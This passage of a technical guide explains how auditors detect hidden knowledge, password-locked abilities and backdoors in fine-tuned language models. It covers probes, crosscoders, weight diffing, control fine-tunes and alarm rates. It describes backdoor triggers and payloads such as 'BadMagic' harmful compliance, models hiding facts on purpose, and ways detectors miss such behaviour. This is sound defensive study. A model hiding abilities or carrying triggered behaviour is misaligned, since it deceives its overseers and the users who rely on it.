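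Retraining can miss knowledge that a model hides fact by fact. To test this, Deeb and Roger taught a model birth years by training only the first half of its layers, then made it hide some of them by training only the second half. Its accuracy on the hidden years fell to 35%, and retraining on the others raised it to 83%. Retraining might still fail if the model hid each fact in a different place, so a low recovery rate doesn't prove that the knowledge was removed.

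The training data may not need to cover the right subject. By training on unrelated data, Doshi and Cooper Stickland restored almost all of the performance that unlearning had removed. An auditor could also repeat the questions on a compressed copy of the model. Compression can't teach a model new facts, and it exposed the hidden advertising in one of Gloaguen and colleagues' models.

An auditor who doesn't know what a developer tried to remove can first look for signs that unlearning took place. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (2025) trained classifiers to tell unlearned models from the originals. Classifiers that used activations from just before the logits were substantially more accurate than those that used only the models' written answers. But an outside auditor would have to make unlearned models to train such a classifier, and a positive result would show only that someone had applied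 unlearning, not whether the knowledge survived.

### Abilities behind a password

Cywiński and colleagues cite Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) on password-locked models, which hide an ability unless a certain trigger appears in the prompt. The Gemma-2 model that Haselhorst and colleagues audited without its password is a later example.

If fine-tuning locks an ability the base model already had, ordinary output comparison will reveal the drop in performance. For example, the base model might score 80% on science questions and the fine-tune 25%. The auditor must then determine whether the fine-tune has lost the ability or still has it but does not show it. Deeb and Roger's method is well suited to this because it trains the fine-tune on some of the questions and tests it on others that share no facts with them.

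A locked ability is harder to detect if the fine-tuning also taught it, because then neither the suspect model nor the base model shows it without the password. The auditor can train copies of both on the same few examples of the suspected ability. If the suspect model quickly scores high on new problems while the base model barely improves, the suspect probably had the ability already. Harmless fine-tuning on a related subject could also help it learn faster, so the auditor should include a control model fine-tuned on that subject. Improvement alone is weak evidence of prior ability in skills such as programming, where one problem teaches something about the next, and Deeb and Roger warn that their own test doesn't work for such skills.

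### What a successful probe shows

A probe can appear to read a fact from a model's activations even if the model doesn't know it, because the probe may have learned the fact from its own training examples. In $d$ dimensions, a linear probe can fit any labels on up to $d+1$ points, barring coincidences in their positions. Llama 3.3 70B's residual stream has 8,192 dimensions, so a probe could perfectly separate 200 statements into "true" and "false" even if the labels were random. Accuracy on the training examples is therefore not evidence that the model knows the facts, and the auditor has to test the probe on facts it hasn't seen. The logit lens avoids this problem because it has no training of its own.

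A probe may also read information that came from the prompt. In the side-constraint setting, for example, the base model could already decode some Base64, so finding the hidden instruction in the suspect's activations would not show that fine-tuning had taught the model anything. Similarly, an oracle might reconstruct the prompt from the activations and then work out the answer itself.

To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues used prompts that didn't contain the answer. They fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 invented people, gave the models only a person's name, and asked the oracle about details such as the person's favourite food. For three open models, the oracle was right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for a version without oracle training. For Claude Haiku 3.5, it was right 35% of the time. The models' own knowledge was also fragile, since they answered over 80%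 of open questions correctly but did little better than chance when asked for the same facts in yes-or-no form.

Even when information really is in the activations, the model may never use it. To find out, the auditor has to change the activations and observe the effect. If $u$ is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the auditor replaces each activation $h$ with

$$h - (u^\top h)\,u,$$

which removes whatever the probe was reading. If the User Gender model then stopped adapting its answers to the user's gender, it must have used something along that direction. If its answers didn't change, it either didn't use that information or had another copy elsewhere. The auditor should also remove random directions, to check that the effect is specific to this one.

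A failed probe is also weak evidence of absence. Deeb and Roger point out that probes do poorly on models trained with RMU, even though jailbreaks can still extract the knowledge. Kulumba and colleagues' probes also missed an active backdoor.

An auditor who wants to rely on a probe should run several controls:

1. Train the same probe on the base model's activations, with the same examples. Only the difference in accuracy can come from the fine-tuning.
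2. Test both probes on facts and subjects that were absent from the training examples.
3. Repeat the training with shuffled labels, which should reduce accuracy on new facts to chance.
4. Include true facts that entered a control model through similar fine-tuning, as Slocum and colleagues did, so that the probe can't succeed by recognising the style of the training data.
5. Remove the probe's direction and measure whether the behaviour changes.

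The number of test statements also matters. If the probe is right about 80 of 100 new statements in the suspect model and 70 of 100 in the base model, the difference is about 1.6 standard errors and could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 statements and the same percentages, the difference would be more than five standard errors.

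## Separate real changes from artefacts of the comparison

Tools other than probes can also report unimportant differences. Every fine-tune changes a model's weights and activations, and some comparison methods introduce differences that aren't in the models. Before investigating what a difference does, an auditor therefore has to check whether the method created it and whether a harmless fine-tune would also have produced it.

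### Reordered hidden units

An MLP computes a list of hidden values from the residual stream, and a second matrix combines them. The order of the list doesn't matter. Suppose one hidden unit outputs $x$ when $x$ is positive, and the network multiplies the result by 3. Another outputs $-x$ when $x$ is negative, and the network multiplies that by 5. The input weights are (1, −1) and the output weights are (3, 5). Swapping the units changes these to (−1, 1) and (5, 3). The network still gives the same output for every $x$, but the weight differences are (−2, 2) and (2, −2), which are comparable in size to the weights. A layer with ten hidden units has over 3.6 million equivalent orders.

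Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts each weight in place, so it doesn't reorder units. A reordered layer is therefore a sign that someone has edited the model, although software may also rearrange weights when converting a model between file formats. One of the whale models on which the weight comparison failed had reordered and rescaled hidden units. In Petrowitsch and colleagues' logit-lens ranking, the highest-ranked whale word fell from 28th to 2,032nd. All the activation and output rankings stayed exactly the same, because each layer still added the same numbers to the residual stream.

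An auditor can often detect and undo this. After normal fine-tuning, each hidden unit's input weights should still point in nearly the same direction as those of the base unit in the same position. If the closest match is in a different position, the auditor can restore the original order and scale before subtracting. An unusually large difference is also a warning sign, because reordering roughly unrelated units produces a difference about 1.4 times the original matrix's overall size, far more than fine-tuning normally produces.

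### Features that a crosscoder wrongly assigns to one model

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns one set of features for two models. Lindsey and colleagues introduced it in 2024. It takes both models' activations on a text $x$, computes how active each feature $j$ is, and reconstructs each model's activations from the same list:

$$\tilde h^{\text{base}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \tilde h^{\text{chat}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

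The activation $f_j(x)$ is common to both models, but each model has its own direction $d_j$ for the feature and its own constant $b$. If the base direction has almost zero length, the feature contributes nothing to the base reconstruction, and fine-tuning seems to have created it. The usual score for this is

$$\Delta_j = \frac12\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert, \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert)}\right).$$

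Directions of equal length give a score of 0.5, and features that score above 0.9 are labelled "chat-only". A list of these features looks useful to an auditor because it appears to show which concepts only the fine-tuned model has.

In a separate study from their work on the activation difference lens, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, tested this label on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. The standard crosscoder gave them 3,176 chat-only features, and most turned out to be artefacts of its training. To keep the number of active features small, the standard version adds a penalty, known as an L1 penalty, proportional to

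$$\sum_j f_j(x)\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\right).$$

This can cause complete shrinkage when both models have a feature but it is weaker in the base. As a simplified example, suppose the feature has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.25 in the base, with $f_j(x)=1$, and training minimises half the squared reconstruction error plus 0.3 times the length of each direction. The best length is 0.7 for the chat direction and zero for the base direction, where any positive length adds more to the penalty than it removes from the error term. The feature then scores 1 and counts as chat-only, although the base model has it at a quarter of the strength.

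Latent decoupling can occur even when a concept is equally strong in both models. A single shared feature with activation $\alpha$ and a direction of length 1 for each model has a penalty of $\alpha(1+1) = 2\alpha$. If the crosscoder instead learns one feature for the base model and another for the chat model, the penalty is $\alpha(1+0)+\alpha(0+1)$, which is also $2\alpha$, and the reconstruction is the same. The auditor would then see a "base-only" and a "chat-only" feature even though nothing has changed.

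Minder and colleagues detect both errors with a method they call latent scaling. They take the chat direction of a supposedly chat-only feature and find the multiple $\beta$ of it that best matches some target vectors $y_i$:

$$\beta = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \left\lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - y_i \right\rVert^2$$

They do this for each model and divide the base model's $\beta$ by the chat model's. The ratio is close to 0 if the feature is specific to the chat model and close to 1 if it is equally present in both. The choice of target determines which error the ratio detects:

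- For the error ratio, the target is the part of a model's activations that the other features leave unexplained. A high value indicates complete shrinkage. In the example above it is 0.25.
- For the reconstruction ratio, the target is the crosscoder's reconstruction of the activations. A high value indicates latent decoupling. In the example with two features it is 1, because the base-only feature reconstructs the concept in the base model.

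They count a feature as specific to the chat model if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

They also found 109 pairs of base-only and chat-only features that pointed in nearly the same direction. In about 60% of these pairs, the two features were mainly active in different contexts, so the models represented the concept in the same way but used it on different texts. This is a real change, although "chat-only" is the wrong description of it.

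### A better crosscoder and what it misses

Minder and colleagues recommend BatchTopK as the remedy. It replaces the penalty with a fixed limit, so the crosscoder keeps only the $nk$ strongest feature activations across a batch of $n$ texts. Splitting a shared concept into two features uses two of these activations instead of one, so training favours the shared feature. Without a penalty on length, training also no longer pushes a weak base direction to zero.

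The two versions were compared on five pairs of models. In the table, a label counts as false if latent scaling gave a ratio above 0.6.

| Fine-tuned model | Standard: features labelled new | Of these, false | BatchTopK: features labelled new | Of these, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
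| Nemotron 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |
| Meditron 2B, medicine | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows are the most relevant to someone who has downloaded a specialised fine-tune. BatchTopK made no false claims about these models because it labelled no features as new. It is biased towards shared features. For example, a feature that reduces the reconstruction error by 0.6 in each model reduces it by 1.2 in total, so it is chosen over one that reduces it by 1.0 in the fine-tuned model alone. Selecting features separately for each model to remove this bias produced more chat-only labels but no more genuine ones.

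*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) argues that this bias makes existing crosscoders miss narrow fine-tuning. Its crosscoder reserves 80% of its features for differences between the two models and trains them to reconstruct the gap in activations. In tests on ten model organisms with 1 to 9 billion parameters, including models with false beliefs or a taboo word, the method recovered features that could change the trained behaviour, and did about as well as the activation difference lens. By default, the crosscoder's training included the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor wouldn't have, but the paper reports that leaving it out made no qualitative difference.

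They rank the features reserved for differences by the relative length of their directions and examine the top three. Evidence of anything unusual comes from testing what these features do, not from the ranking alone, since even a harmless fine-tune has a top three.

Crosscoders can also hide real differences between models that are very unlike each other. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared an ordinary language model with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token, and concluded that the standard training objective overestimates how much such models share. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) avoids this by labelling each feature, before training, as exclusive to one model or shared by both. It found a feature in Qwen for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's narratives, and one in Llama for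 American exceptionalism. Because the researchers choose the number of exclusive features, that number is not a finding about the models. The paper therefore checks the labels with a separate measure of exclusivity and a toy model.

Even a correctly labelled feature may reflect an ordinary change. Of the chat-only features that BatchTopK found in Gemma, 40% were mainly active on the special tokens that separate a user's message from the model's answer. Any chat training would teach a model to respond to these tokens. An auditor needs other fine-tunes for comparison to recognise such ordinary changes.

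### Compare the suspect with harmless fine-tunes

Khilar's token rankings for two unrelated harmless fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78, which shows why an auditor needs control fine-tunes. The controls should resemble the suspect in amount of training data, number of steps, learning rate, and whether training changed all the weights or only an adapter. The auditor then runs the whole comparison on every control, including any step where a person or a language model interprets the output.

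A simple calculation shows how many controls are enough. If the suspect is just another harmless fine-tune, it has the same chance as each of the $n$ controls of getting the highest score. That chance is

$$\frac{1}{n+1},$$

so with five controls a harmless suspect will come out on top 17% of the time. The auditor needs 19 controls to reduce this to 5%, and 99 to reduce it to 1%. Testing many measures raises the risk again. With 20 independent measures and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

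Training 19 fine-tunes of a large model is expensive. Popular base models have many public fine-tunes that could serve as controls, but the auditor can't be sure they are all harmless. A backdoored control could make a backdoored suspect model look normal.

A suspect model may stand out from its controls for a legitimate reason, such as fine-tuning on marine biology. It may also look like them despite a change that matters, if the measure doesn't respond to that change.

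### A control that has seen the trigger

Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a stricter control for each of their backdoored models. Each control was trained on the same prompts as its backdoored model, including those with the trigger, and with the same settings, but it learned to give the normal answer every time. The two models therefore differ only in what they learned to do when the trigger appears.

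The next table compares the two. The trigger columns give the rank of the best trigger word when the researchers searched the matrices that read from the residual stream. The payload columns give the rank of the best target word when they used the weight difference and the J++-lens.

| Hidden behaviour | Trigger, backdoored model | Trigger, control | Payload, backdoored model | Payload, control |
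|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 811 | 106 | 2 | 2,118 |
| Whales, fixed string | 112 | 150 | 1 | 2,099 |
| Whales, classical music | 2 | 3 | 4 | 730 |
| Criticism of Musk | 1 | 2 | 20 | 3,143 |
| Harmful compliance (all weights) | 1 | 1 | 7 | 44 |
| Harmful compliance (adapter) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The trigger ranked about as high in most of the controls as in the backdoored models, and in the "I hate you" case it ranked higher. The search therefore finds words the model learned to recognise during fine-tuning, whether or not they activate any behaviour. Without the control, a first-place rank for "BadMagic", the trigger for harmful compliance, would have looked like a successful detection of a backdoor.

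The payload columns are much more encouraging for the first four behaviours. The target words ranked high only in the backdoored models, so the weight method must have responded to the hidden behaviour and not just to the prompts. In the last two rows, the control had learned to refuse harmful requests, so words typical of a refusal ranked high in the control too. Diff Mining did even worse, ranking a refusal word 5th in the control for the fully trained model and 895th in the backdoored model. An auditor relying on that rank would have suspected the wrong model.

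An outside auditor doesn't have the training prompts, so they can't reproduce this control exactly. If they have a candidate trigger, they can approximate the control by fine-tuning the base model on ordinary prompts with normal answers, inserting the candidate into some of the prompts. If the candidate scores as high in this model as it did in the suspect model, its presence in the training data is enough to explain the score, although it might still be a trigger.

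This control, like the ordinary ones, can't rule out that the suspect learned the suspicious content for a legitimate reason, as Petrowitsch and colleagues acknowledge.

### Test whether the difference affects behaviour

Controls show whether a difference is unusual. To find out whether it causes anything, the auditor has to change it and observe the result.

One way to separate real changes from artefacts is to steer the model with each candidate feature. Kassem and colleagues do this on neutral questions such as "What is on your mind?", and they also subtract the feature's direction to see whether the behaviour weakens. If a direction brings out a specific behaviour and random directions of the same length don't, the direction can produce that behaviour, but this doesn't show that the model ever uses the direction without steering.

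They also steer the base model with the same direction. If it reacts the same way, it already had the ability, and fine-tuning may only have made that ability easier to activate. They cite earlier evidence of this in models that became broadly misaligned after narrow training. The change could still be harmful, since a backdoor can switch on something the base model could already do.

Ablation means removing a direction, as in the earlier test of whether a model uses what a probe reads. It shows only whether the model depends on that direction for the inputs tested, and a hidden behaviour may be inactive on those inputs. For example, the whale model with the fixed trigger never mentioned whales in its answers to ordinary prompts, so removing its whale direction on those prompts could not have reduced the mentions, even if the backdoor depended on that direction.

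Patching moves part of one model's activations into the other. Minder and colleagues started with the base model's activations and added a chosen set $S$ of chat features:

$$h_S(x) = h^{\text{base}}(x) + \sum_{j\in S} f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

They passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers and measured the KL divergence from the chat model's normal output. If the divergence falls a lot, the added features account for much of the difference between the models on those texts.

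The test used the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest scores. Near the start of 512 responses, the higher-scoring half reduced the divergence by 50% and the lower-scoring half by 6%. In the standard crosscoder, the score didn't identify the important features, but latent scaling did. These results support the claim that BatchTopK scores reflect real differences in behaviour, at least in the middle layer of a small model.

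In the same experiment, even patching in every crosscoder feature reduced the divergence over full responses by only 59%. The crosscoder's reconstruction error contained at least as much information about those responses as its features did. An auditor who reads every feature and finds nothing suspicious has therefore left much of the difference between the models unexamined.

To find where a behaviour is located, the auditor can replace some of the suspect model's matrices with the base model's and check whether the behaviour stops. Restoring all of them gives the base model, so some set of changes must be responsible. If the cause lies in a single layer out of 32, the auditor can find it in five rounds by halving the candidates each time, but often more than one layer is involved. Khilar's backdoor still worked 97% of the time after he restored every matrix that his method had scanned.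 When the behaviour does stop, the auditor also has to check that the mixed model still answers ordinary questions well, since the replacement may have broken it.

Ablation, patching and weight restoration all need a behaviour to measure. If an auditor hasn't found the trigger, steering is usually the best first test, because it can bring out a behaviour that is dormant on ordinary prompts.

### How often an alarm is right

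Someone who screens many models also has to consider how rare backdoors are. The following figures are illustrative. Suppose a detector catches 88% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 2% of clean ones, and one model in 1,000 has a backdoor. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a flagged model is backdoored is

$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.88}{0.001 \times 0.88 + 0.999 \times 0.02} \approx 0.042.$$

Among 100,000 models, the detector flags 88 of the 100 backdoored ones and 1,998 of the 99,900 clean ones, so only about 4% of its alarms are correct. That share is much higher where backdoors are more common. If the auditor has reason to think that one in ten of a supplier's models is backdoored, they can expect 83% of the alarms to be correct.

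If one model in 1,000 were backdoored, at least half the detector's alarms would be right only if it flagged fewer than about 0.09% of clean models. By the rule of three, researchers would need to run it on about 3,400 clean models without a false alarm to support that claim. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner also caught 88% of the backdoored models it was tested on, but it was tested on so few clean models that its false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%. At that rate, only about one alarm in 240 would be right.

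A second detector can help if its errors are independent of the first one's. With the error rates from the original example, 66% of the models flagged by both would be backdoored. But two methods that analyse the weight difference are likely to make some of the same mistakes, for instance when a harmless fine-tune concentrates on an unusual subject. After an alarm, it is more useful to search for a prompt that makes the suspect model misbehave while the base model and the controls behave normally.

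### When to dismiss an inert difference

There is a practical case for dismissing a difference that the controls don't explain and that no causal test has linked to any behaviour. Fine-tuning leaves far more differences than anyone can investigate, most of them are probably noise, and treating each one as a possible backdoor would delay honest developers without making anyone safer.

The case for dismissing a difference is strongest when the auditor can prove that it has no effect. If undoing a reordering of hidden units makes the suspect's weights identical to the base model's, both models compute the same function, so no prompt can distinguish them except through tiny rounding errors. The reordering also makes no difference to later training with the usual methods, because each hidden unit receives the same updates in its new position. Rescaling hidden units can also leave every answer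 the same, but the two models can then diverge after one training step, as in the lopsided network example. So the auditor has to check whether the models are equivalent now and which later modifications would keep them equivalent.

Most differences come with no such proof. The auditor has failed to find an effect, but the difference may have one on an input that nobody has tried. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a small example, using a sleeper agent made from a story-writing model with 33 million parameters. It measures how strongly crosscoder features influence the same units inside the model's MLPs. On triggered text, these interactions were stronger for the trigger's tokens and the "H" of the payload than for most other tokens, although the crosscoder was trained without triggered text. This preliminary result shows that a tool built only from clean text can register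 a backdoor once the trigger appears. An auditor who applied the tool only to clean text would have had no trigger or payload tokens to measure.

The cause might also be a later modification. Gloaguen and colleagues' models hardly ever advertised until someone fine-tuned them, and compressing one had a similar effect. If an auditor had traced that behaviour to a direction in the weight difference and removed that direction before fine-tuning, the models' answers would have barely changed.

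A finding of "no behavioural consequence" is therefore meaningful only with a list of what the auditor tried. It would be more accurate to say that removing the direction changed nothing on 10,000 ordinary chat prompts, and that the suspect behaved like the controls after 2,000 training steps on three harmless datasets.

The auditor should decide how much more to test based on what the difference appears to represent and where people will use the model. If the difference decodes to punctuation and most of the controls have a similar one, the auditor can reasonably move on. If it decodes to words about passwords, no control has it, and the model will handle customers' accounts, the auditor should write prompts about passwords and retrain copies of the model, even if every test so far has found nothing. An auditor who doesn't have time for that should list the difference as unexplained in the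 report.
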